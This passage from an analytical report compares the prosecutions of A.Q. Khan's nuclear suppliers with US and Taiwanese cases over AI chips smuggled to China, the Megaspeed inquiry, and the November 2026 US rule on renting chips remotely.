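The sequence of events gives each explanation some support. Sanctions help to explain why Libya sought better relations years before the Iraq war, and the war may explain why it made a serious offer in March 2003. The failure of the centrifuge programme also made it easier to give up, as the Robb–Silberman commission suggested. But none of these explains why Libya accepted a visit so soon after learning of the seizure. The commission called the seizure a "critical factor" in Libya's decision to open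 its programmes to scrutiny. The seizure also gave the negotiators evidence they could show the Libyans without exposing all their informants.

Without the seizure, Gaddafi might have hidden part of his nuclear programme, as he did with his chemical weapons. After his overthrow in 2011, the new government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared. American intelligence on his chemical programme had been much weaker than on the nuclear one, so he had a better chance of hiding part of it. He would probably have sought a deal with the West anyway, but the seizure and the recording made it much harder to get one while keeping his centrifuges.

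In January and March 2004, British and American teams removed the equipment, which included metal-forming machines and 38 tons of maraging steel. Libya may therefore have been planning to make its own P-2 rotors.

### Khan's confession

Because the seizure was bound to alert Khan, Tenet approached Musharraf beforehand. They met in Musharraf's hotel suite in New York, on 25 September 2003 according to Tobey. Tenet told him that Khan had stolen Pakistan's secrets and sold them, and showed him centrifuge drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. This argument was easier to make to a Pakistani president than one about proliferation, because it presented Khan, a national hero, as a traitor.

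In passages of his memoir quoted by Dawn, Musharraf writes that he recognised the P-1 from the part numbers, dates and signatures on the drawings and did not know what to say. Tenet recalled that he and Musharraf met alone, without note-takers, and that Musharraf only thanked him and promised to take care of it. Lawler, who was not in the room, says Musharraf announced that he was going to kill Khan.

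The text Fox News published as *The A.Q. Khan Report by Pakistan ISI* omits this meeting from its account of how the investigation began. It says the government acted on press reports after Iran and Libya had agreed to abandon their programmes, but Musharraf's memoir shows that he had seen the evidence months before Libya's announcement.

Musharraf was slow to act against Khan. The US deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, brought him further evidence on 6 October 2003. Early in 2004, Secretary of State Colin Powell phoned to warn him that Washington would make the matter public within weeks. On 4 February, Khan apologised on Pakistani television for what he called an "error of judgment". He spoke in English, so he was probably addressing foreign governments as well as Pakistanis. Musharraf pardoned him conditionally the next day, and Khan remained under house arrest until 2009, according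 to The Washington Times (2010). Pakistan detained many of his colleagues but had prosecuted none of them by 2005. Pakistan gave Khan a state funeral when he died in October 2021.

### The prosecutions

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key members. The table gives the outcomes for nine of the best-known people outside Pakistan. It relies mainly on Albright and Rietz, but the Tinners' sentences come from DW.

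| Person | Country | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | None | Four years' detention under an internal security law |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme | Five and a half years in prison, of which he served two |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Nuclear supply offences involving Libya and Pakistan | A long prison term, replaced by five years' conditional imprisonment, mostly house arrest |
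| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Nuclear supply offences in the same case | As for Wisser |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Violating the War Materiel Act by helping Libya | Two years, suspended |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | As for Friedrich | 50 months, already served |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | As for Friedrich | 41 months, already served |
| Peter Griffin | Britain and the United Arab Emirates (investigations) | None | No prosecution; he denied any dealings with Libya |
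| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Exporting goods to Pakistan without a licence | Conviction in December 2005 |

South African courts imposed nominal prison terms of up to 18 years. Albright and Rietz give Marco Tinner's sentence as 2.4 years, probably an error for 3.4, which would match the 41 months DW reports. Urs and Marco Tinner, who had worked for the CIA, and Tahir, who was never charged, spent the longest in custody.

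### Why so few went to prison

Weak export laws in Pakistan and Malaysia gave prosecutors there little legal basis for charges, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 came too late to help. Some suppliers had worked quite openly for years. Griffin told the *New York Times* that he had supplied Pakistan for two decades. In *Musharraf's Mess* (2004), Henderson recalls writing about Griffin's company in the *Financial Times* in 1979.

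Even where a suitable law existed, prosecutors had to show that a supplier knew what the goods were for, and the evidence was often in another country. Albright and Hinderstein found that some investigators did not know what had already been discovered about their own citizens by their counterparts abroad.

Intelligence agencies often held the most useful evidence and did not want it discussed in court. When Swiss authorities began investigating the Tinner family in 2004, American officials privately vouched for the family, and increasingly senior officials then pressed for favourable treatment. In 2007 the Swiss government blocked any prosecution over the CIA's activities in Switzerland and secretly had most of the Tinner files destroyed. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from copies that survived elsewhere, but the United States gave them no legal assistance. The judges accepted a plea bargain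 because they thought a full trial might collapse and the family might go free.

The prosecutors had recommended short sentences partly because the Tinners had helped the CIA. The judges were less impressed by this help. The family refused to say what it had achieved, and the court concluded that they had helped mainly out of fear and a desire for money, at a time when Tahir was behind with his payments. According to evidence the judges presented, the Tinners had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir. The judges regarded Friedrich as the ringleader and could not understand why he had received the lightest sentence.

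Albright and Rietz argue that the convictions will still deter other smugglers. That seems optimistic, given that the supposed ringleader spent only five months in custody and his family had earned millions. But harsher sentences might have discouraged other people inside smuggling networks from becoming informants. Albright and Rietz think Washington could have avoided much of the trouble by having the Tinners admit their guilt at the start, cooperate fully with the Swiss and ask for leniency in return.

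## US and Taiwanese prosecutions over smuggled AI servers

Prosecutors who pursued Khan's suppliers often lacked a suitable law or needed evidence from another country. American prosecutors of AI chip smugglers have had fewer of these problems, because the export rules were in force when the chips left and many of the companies, warehouses and bank accounts were in the United States. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five Justice Department cases. Some have pleaded guilty, but most of the public information about the cases comes from prosecutors.

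### Janford Realtor

In November 2025, US prosecutors charged two American citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors say Janford Realtor LLC, nominally a property company in Tampa, Florida, was a front for buying the chips and never completed a property deal.

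Two of the four defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled Janford, according to the indictment as Fortune (2025) reported it. They and a third defendant, Jing Chen, allegedly found customers in China before ordering chips through Janford and another American company. Janford was a poor cover because an estate agency has no obvious use for data-centre hardware. Ho apparently recognised this, and in May 2025 he tried to rename the firm "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

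The group allegedly planned four exports. The Edge Singapore reported that the first two took 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. That is enough for 50 standard servers. The chips travelled through Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026). Law enforcement stopped the other two exports, which included 50 of the newer H200s.

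Janford received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The defendants had to buy the chips out of this money, so the nearly $4 million that FOX 13 says they made was revenue rather than profit. If all of it was for the 400 A100s, customers paid about $9,700 per chip. Federal agents in another case valued A100s at about $7,800 each, so the profit may have been modest.

The fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, had been a consultant to the company Corvex and was about to join it as an employee. Corvex told Fortune that it had no part in the alleged scheme and had withdrawn its job offer.

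### Hao Global and the SANDKYAN labels

Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global from Missouri City, near Houston. The US attorney there called the company "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". The Dallas Express reported that Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to illegally exporting H100 and H200 chips, and that they had received more than $50 million from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026.

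The usual figure for the case, $160 million, includes attempted as well as completed exports, although CyberScoop describes it as the value of chips that Hao Global sold to Chinese businesses. In the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

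The most detailed account of how the chips moved is an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* by Tyler Fox (2025), a special agent of the Bureau of Industry and Security. Fox wrote it to justify charging another man, Benlin Yuan, so it gives only the government's side. It does not name Hao Global, but the firm it calls "Houston Company-1" appears to be the same one.

This Houston company bought at least $60 million worth of chips from a large American technology firm. Some of the money came through front companies, and at least $1.5 million came directly from a logistics company in Hong Kong. On 14 March 2025 one batch was ready for collection at the seller's distribution centre. It reached a warehouse in New York the next day. The warehouse operator's orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. Visitors who called themselves engineers opened the boxes, tested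 the equipment and repacked it. Trucks then took the pallets to a shipping company's warehouse, also in New York.

From March to May 2025 the shipping company filed export declarations for "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board". It stated that no licence was required, left the classification code blank and gave the destination as an air freight centre near Toronto's airport. The bill of lading for one such shipment, three pallets in mid-March, listed the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. The supposed exporter was a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

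On 12 May, an undercover agent visited a New Jersey warehouse that the same operator had begun to use. He found two engineers covering Nvidia's product codes with printed stickers for a brand called SANDKYAN, which does not seem to exist. One of them told him in Mandarin that the change was for "export purposes". By the next day, the boxes had new labels describing the contents as adapters made in Taiwan. Agents removed equipment worth about $30.3 million, including 91 boards that held eight H200s each.

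The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One offered him $1 million for their return, provided that inspectors could check the goods first. On 27 May six inspectors opened every box and compared the contents with an inventory. The $1 million then arrived in a Houston bank account that the government had set up to receive it. When three trucks came for the chips the next morning, federal agents openly detained them. One participant told the others to "dissolve this group chat" and "delete everyone."

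The owners still hoped to get the chips back, but they needed a legitimate buyer to do so. In June they circulated a document on how to present an American IT company as the buyer. It said that one possible seller was a shell company that could not survive close scrutiny, and suggested building it a simple website. Nobody had yet written the contracts and invoices for the sale.

Yuan, a Canadian citizen, ran this IT company, which had its offices in Virginia and belonged to a Beijing firm. At least four of the six inspectors worked for him. Fox alleges that he agreed to keep them from mentioning China and later helped devise a false explanation for the authorities. Some of his messages could be read differently, since after the seizure he asked what the Hong Kong company had to do with the goods and wrote that any reply should be "based on the facts". But he also warned colleagues that altered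 documents would look suspicious, which suggests he knew they were considering using them. Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate export law. Prosecutors separately charged Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the Chinese owner of a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle goods, according to Mondaq.

A smaller batch of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, shows how easily the smugglers could change a shipment's declared destination. They stored the chips at Yuan's offices, where an employee secretly helping the investigators removed the Nvidia labels and gave those labels to agents. On 3 June, agents found the chips in a New Jersey warehouse, falsely labelled "contactor controllers" and declared as bound for a company in Germany. Three days later, the chips were booked to Taipei under a different shipper, with an invoice that called them "PCIE modules", a general name for computer components.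 The bureau stopped them before the flight.

### Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, California, was a more plausible buyer than Janford because it actually sold computer equipment. Federal agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he sent servers worth more than $300 million to China. He is charged with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money.

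The indictment covers 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors allege that Earthmade bought restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false papers that named acceptable users (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each, and arranged their shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

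Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies normally charge to move goods rather than pay for them, so these transfers might have been easier to spot than the false papers. An FBI official said Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government, a claim that is not among the details Kovar reports from the indictment. The charges do not depend on that claim, because exporting the servers to any buyer in China required a licence.

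Exports to Malaysia or Singapore did not need a licence at the time. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case, with the same route as Earthmade's, in which the papers therefore looked valid when the goods left. The smuggler needed only a false destination and, unlike the invented Palm Harbour, did not have to get past a licensing official.

The November 2026 rule addresses this weakness by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. It would have forced Earthmade and Janford either to apply for licences or to lie about more than the destination. It would have made less difference to the New Jersey shipments, because an exporter who declares chips as adapters doesn't apply for a licence.

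Sellers can sometimes stop a suspicious order themselves. In March 2026 prosecutors charged two Americans and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. A company's checks are less useful if its senior people want the sale to go through, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro.

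### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

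Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the indictment accuses them of directing executives at an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of these servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

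As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put some shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped arrange a "friendly" auditor, control what auditors could see, and produce false leases, because the buyer had to explain where it was keeping so many machines.

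It also had to show them to Super Micro's auditors. The defendants allegedly obtained thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, and put them in the warehouses where the real ones were supposed to be. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. At the price Lui allegedly paid, that many real ones would have cost nearly $600 million.

On December 18, the day before an end-use check by the US Commerce Department, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attached them to the dummies and their boxes, and put everything in Super Micro packaging. Prosecutors allege that Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm during the check and answered a Commerce officer's questions falsely.

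The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not claim that the officer was fooled. It still shows a limit of end-use checks, because the random inspections that Grunewald and Fist proposed would find missing chips only if inspectors could recognise real ones. An inspector who counted boxes and read the serial numbers might have found nothing wrong in this warehouse, but switching on a few machines would have revealed the fraud.

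### What the $2.5 billion and $510 million measure

According to the Justice Department's summary, the Southeast Asian company paid Super Micro roughly $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025. The department does not claim in the summary that all of these servers went to China. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the technology that the defendants conspired to send to China, as in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

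The $510 million covers only the American-assembled servers allegedly sent to China from late April to mid-May 2025, and prosecutors give it as a minimum. Dennis treats it as the part of the $2.5 billion that reached China, which leaves out anything the buyer sent there at other times. If the prosecutors' allegations are correct, the total diverted was at least $510 million and could have been as much as about $2.5 billion.

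At Earthmade's price of $280,000 per server, even the lower figure of $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers containing more than 14,000 chips. The real number may have been smaller, because newer models cost more. The company made a fifth of its purchases for the two years in those few weeks.

Dennis's total of roughly $974 million for four cases has the same problem. It adds the $510 million from Super Micro to $300 million from Earthmade, $160 million from Hao Global and $3.89 million from Janford. The total is not an estimate of what reached China, because it combines a few weeks of one alleged scheme with the whole of others, includes exports that failed, and counts Janford's payments instead of the value of its chips.

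### Pleas and evidence in the Super Micro case

Sun at first pleaded not guilty, but on 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including one he had not faced in March, which concerns obstruction of justice. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November. That is probably wrong, because *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the plea was part of a deal. Sun must give information and testify if prosecutors ask him to. He is under home detention in New York, and a judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

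Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was due to begin on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*. It moved to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might help the defence, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). A more recent EconoTimes report gives his next court date as 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

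Sun's guilty plea establishes what he did, but not what Liaw knew. Sun could be an important witness against Liaw, because he can explain what the messages between the participants meant. Liaw's lawyers can reply that Sun may get a lighter sentence for testifying.

Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said the company had been deceived. The company dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two defendants, and its independent directors began an investigation that also covers its compliance programme. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. The indictment partly supports the company, since the defendants would not have needed thousands of dummy servers if its compliance staff had been part of the scheme. But the August statement covers only current leaders, which excludes Liaw, a former senior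 vice president and director, and Super Micro was paid for the servers wherever they ended up.

Proving what each defendant knew is likely to be the hardest part of several of these cases, as it was with Khan's suppliers. Prosecutors usually need private messages or a cooperating witness to do it. EconoTimes reports that an American judge has excluded key evidence in one of the five Justice Department cases, but it does not identify the case or the evidence, so the ruling's effect on the prosecution is hard to judge.

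### The indictment in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 servers containing B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips per server, that would be about 600 Blackwell-generation chips, which the US government still does not allow Nvidia to sell in China.

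The Keelung charges include breach of trust but not violations of American export rules. As Fox's affidavit explains, American law covers re-exports of controlled goods from one foreign country to another, even by foreigners. But a Taiwanese court enforces Taiwanese law, under which failing to obtain an American licence is not in itself a crime, so the prosecutors had to base their case on other alleged conduct.

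Taiwan's criminal code defines breach of trust as disloyally managing someone else's affairs, for unlawful gain or to do harm, and causing them a loss. An employee who helped a customer deceive the employer about where servers were going might fit this definition. The employer would be the victim, and prosecutors would have to prove disloyalty and a loss, but not that the servers went to China. The defence could argue that the company lost nothing because it received the full price. Prosecutors might cite the harm to its reputation or the risk of American penalties, but a court may not accept these as a loss.

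The same limits would apply if Taiwanese prosecutors took up the Super Micro case. Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, so American prosecutors may be unable to bring Chang to trial while he stays there. A Taiwanese court could try him only for an offence under Taiwanese law.

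## Megaspeed and the renting of AI chips outside China

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, reportedly bought nearly twice as much Nvidia hardware as the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case, but prosecutors have not charged anyone over the purchases. The case is also harder to judge because Megaspeed rents out computing over the internet, so Chinese companies could have used its chips without any servers entering China.

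### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed fills data centres with AI chips and rents them to customers. It operates in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Thairath Online, and within three years of its founding it was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It was formerly called 7Road International. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* traces it to a Chinese gaming business with links to the state. Senator Cotton (2025), a Republican, told the Commerce Department that the parent business was a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

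EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases since 2023 at $4.6–4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 processors. That is about $35,000 per processor, roughly what Earthmade allegedly paid, so the dollar total and the processor count are at least consistent.

A much larger figure, $13.3 billion, comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed, but it is a poor measure of how many chips Megaspeed had. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the figure covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025. The records include about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also include $3.6 billion in deposits from a unit of Alibaba,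 the Chinese online retailer and cloud company. If Megaspeed spent a customer's deposit on servers, the total could count the same money twice.

### Why investigators suspect diversion

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its known data centres seemed to need. Americans saw some of its orders still in their boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Both could have an innocent explanation, since data-centre companies often buy chips before their buildings have power and may keep some sites confidential. But an inspector would also expect to find unopened boxes if the servers were waiting to go somewhere else.

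American investigators have been looking into whether Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence and whether it is really a Chinese company despite its registration in Singapore, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). If it is Chinese, it could have broken the law without moving any chips to China, because the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries applies wherever they operate. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) notes that officials reaffirmed this requirement after dropping other parts of the chip rules.

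The Alibaba deals raise a similar problem. Reuters found that Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had agreements with Megaspeed for Blackwell-based systems and for computing capacity through 2028. If Apex only rented capacity, the export rules at the time did not clearly forbid it. If it acquired the machines, someone needed a licence, even if the machines never left Malaysia. Large cloud customers also pay in advance to reserve capacity, so the size of the deposits doesn't prove that Alibaba was paying for the hardware. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

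### The investigation

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the next steps in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not disclose what the check found.

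Singapore's police have been conducting their own investigation into suspected breaches of Singaporean law, as Newsio reported in October 2025.

Megaspeed did much of its buying while American officials were already suspicious. The *New York Times* reported that in June 2024 the company was about to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that the company imported another $787 million of Nvidia hardware after Nvidia cut it off. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, so its refusal to sell would not have stopped a middleman who already had stock.

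Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department stepped back from its Megaspeed inquiry. The *New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and told them he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. Both accounts could be true, since prosecutors often ask a regulator to wait while they build a criminal case. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).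 House Democrats have asked for records that might settle the dispute.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Megaspeed and Apex. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not claim that any diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

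The listing came 17 months after the site check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about the delay and asked whether Nvidia had been selling to "pass-through shell companies". But the delay may have had little to do with Megaspeed. The department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025 and had held back more than 100 other names while the administration tried to avoid a confrontation with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

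Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. Public Trust Tracker had found no public charges or court filings against it by 1 December. Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia either. Nvidia has received a subpoena but is not the focus of the investigation, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by the company or its chief executive. The records Reuters reviewed did not show hardware reaching China. The public evidence gives good reason to ask where Megaspeed's chips are, but does not yet establish their location.

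### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said that nobody was diverting the company's most advanced chips to China, but he changed his position in the first week of December 2026.

On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang in private for 12 hours. In his written opening statement he told them that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." In the statement he prepared for the Senate Banking Committee two days later, this became "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, observes that the wording changed from what Megaspeed did to only what Huang believed. Evidence of diversion that contradicted the first version would not necessarily contradict the second. Huang also dropped a sentence saying he believed Nvidia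 had complied with all export laws, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang went further and said that, "regretfully", he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling into China. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, said Huang had already conceded in the private session that some chips had been diverted. Huang was speaking about smuggling in general and did not accuse Megaspeed. The new wording may reflect legal caution while a criminal investigation is open, so it is weak evidence of what Megaspeed did.

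Huang's account of the timing is more awkward for Nvidia. He said he learned of the government's investigation in 2024, and that Nvidia later found out Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation and only after officials had asked for the sales records. In Nvidia's defence, an investigation does not establish guilt, and exports to a genuinely Singaporean company did not then need a licence. Still, in not wanting Nvidia to look into those chips, Megaspeed behaved much like the buyers in the smuggling cases.

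Huang has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, the Megaspeed executive whom officials interviewed in June 2025. American officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, and lawmakers want to know whether the relationship affected how Nvidia treated Megaspeed. He told the Senate that he never gave her sensitive information and had not believed she was a spy. China calls the spying allegation "groundless", and Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

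### Renting instead of importing

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to train a model on 5,000 chips that it cannot legally import. It signs a contract with a data-centre company in Malaysia, uploads its training data and software, and starts the job from an office in Hangzhou. After the chips have run for several weeks, it downloads the finished weights. Nobody has forged a shipping document or changed a label, and an inspector could still find every chip in Malaysia.

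Renting a chip and using it over a network is called remote access. Until November 2026, American export rules controlled who received a chip but did not clearly restrict remote access. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, a company that could not buy a processor could still rent time on it.

Uranium enrichment is also available as a service. A power company can send its uranium to a firm like Urenco and get it back enriched, but the material has to cross borders in both directions, and officials can weigh it each time. A Chinese developer who rents chips abroad sends and receives only data, and for most purposes the result is as useful as if the chips had been in China.

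Renting does carry risks for the customer, because the operator can end the service and an American rule can force it to. The customer also has to trust a foreign company with its data and weights, which would deter a military laboratory more than an online retailer. A company that smuggles chips into China avoids these risks, but it has to pay the smugglers and may have trouble getting repairs.

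### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Officials wrote it quickly and will take public comments until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own rule, and it suggests some friction within the administration over who had let the problem grow.

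The main provision now requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries. They include China and all three of Khan's known customers. BIS will consider each application on its merits. The requirement also applies if a data centre begins serving such companies after the chips have arrived, so an operator cannot avoid it by importing chips for a local customer and later renting them to a Chinese one.

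BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, engineers multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips perform nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives each a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to

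12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 standard servers. With the faster B200, a Blackwell chip, it is about 330. The 136,000 processors that Megaspeed reportedly acquired would exceed the limit about 180 times over if they were all H100s.

Without a licence, a Chinese company can thus still rent enough chips to run a model for many users or adapt an existing one, but not the thousands that Grunewald and Fist thought a leading developer needed even in 2023. If it rented 700 chips at each of ten data centres to train one model, the chips would have to exchange results constantly, and BIS counts facilities as one if operators link them to work as a unit. The limit will therefore hinder training more than everyday use, which operators can divide among separate sites. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models at home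 and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows its users. Operators must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to qualify. The exemption spares ordinary businesses, but the same chips can also train a language model, and an official visiting the building cannot easily tell what they are being used for.

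### Five countries and a 90-day deadline

The second main provision, aimed at physical smuggling, requires licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department can add more countries. The department is also considering import restrictions and other penalties for governments that tolerate evasion. If the rule had existed in 2023, Megaspeed would have needed approval to import chips into Malaysia and Singapore, and officials could have asked where it planned to install them.

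The exemption for American-headquartered companies also covers their foreign subsidiaries, provided that the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia with less paperwork than a Malaysian competitor, but it is still subject to the limit on renting to Chinese customers. The exemption also gives smugglers a reason to present an American company as the buyer, much as the owners of the seized chips in the Hao Global investigation tried to do.

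Data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat should deter an operator that needs a steady supply of new Nvidia chips, but it is weaker against one that already has all the chips it wants, because the United States cannot easily take them back. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains "contestable" assertions by BIS about the legal status of earlier rentals. How courts treat those assertions could affect any case against Megaspeed based on renting rather than smuggling.

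Beijing has called the controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Under the rule, a Malaysian company may need Washington's permission to serve a Chinese customer from a building in Malaysia, even if both are obeying Malaysian law. The US government responds that the chips depend on American technology and that buyers accept conditions on their use. BIS, which already restricts exports of the chips to Chinese military and intelligence agencies, also argues that rented computing could help those agencies.

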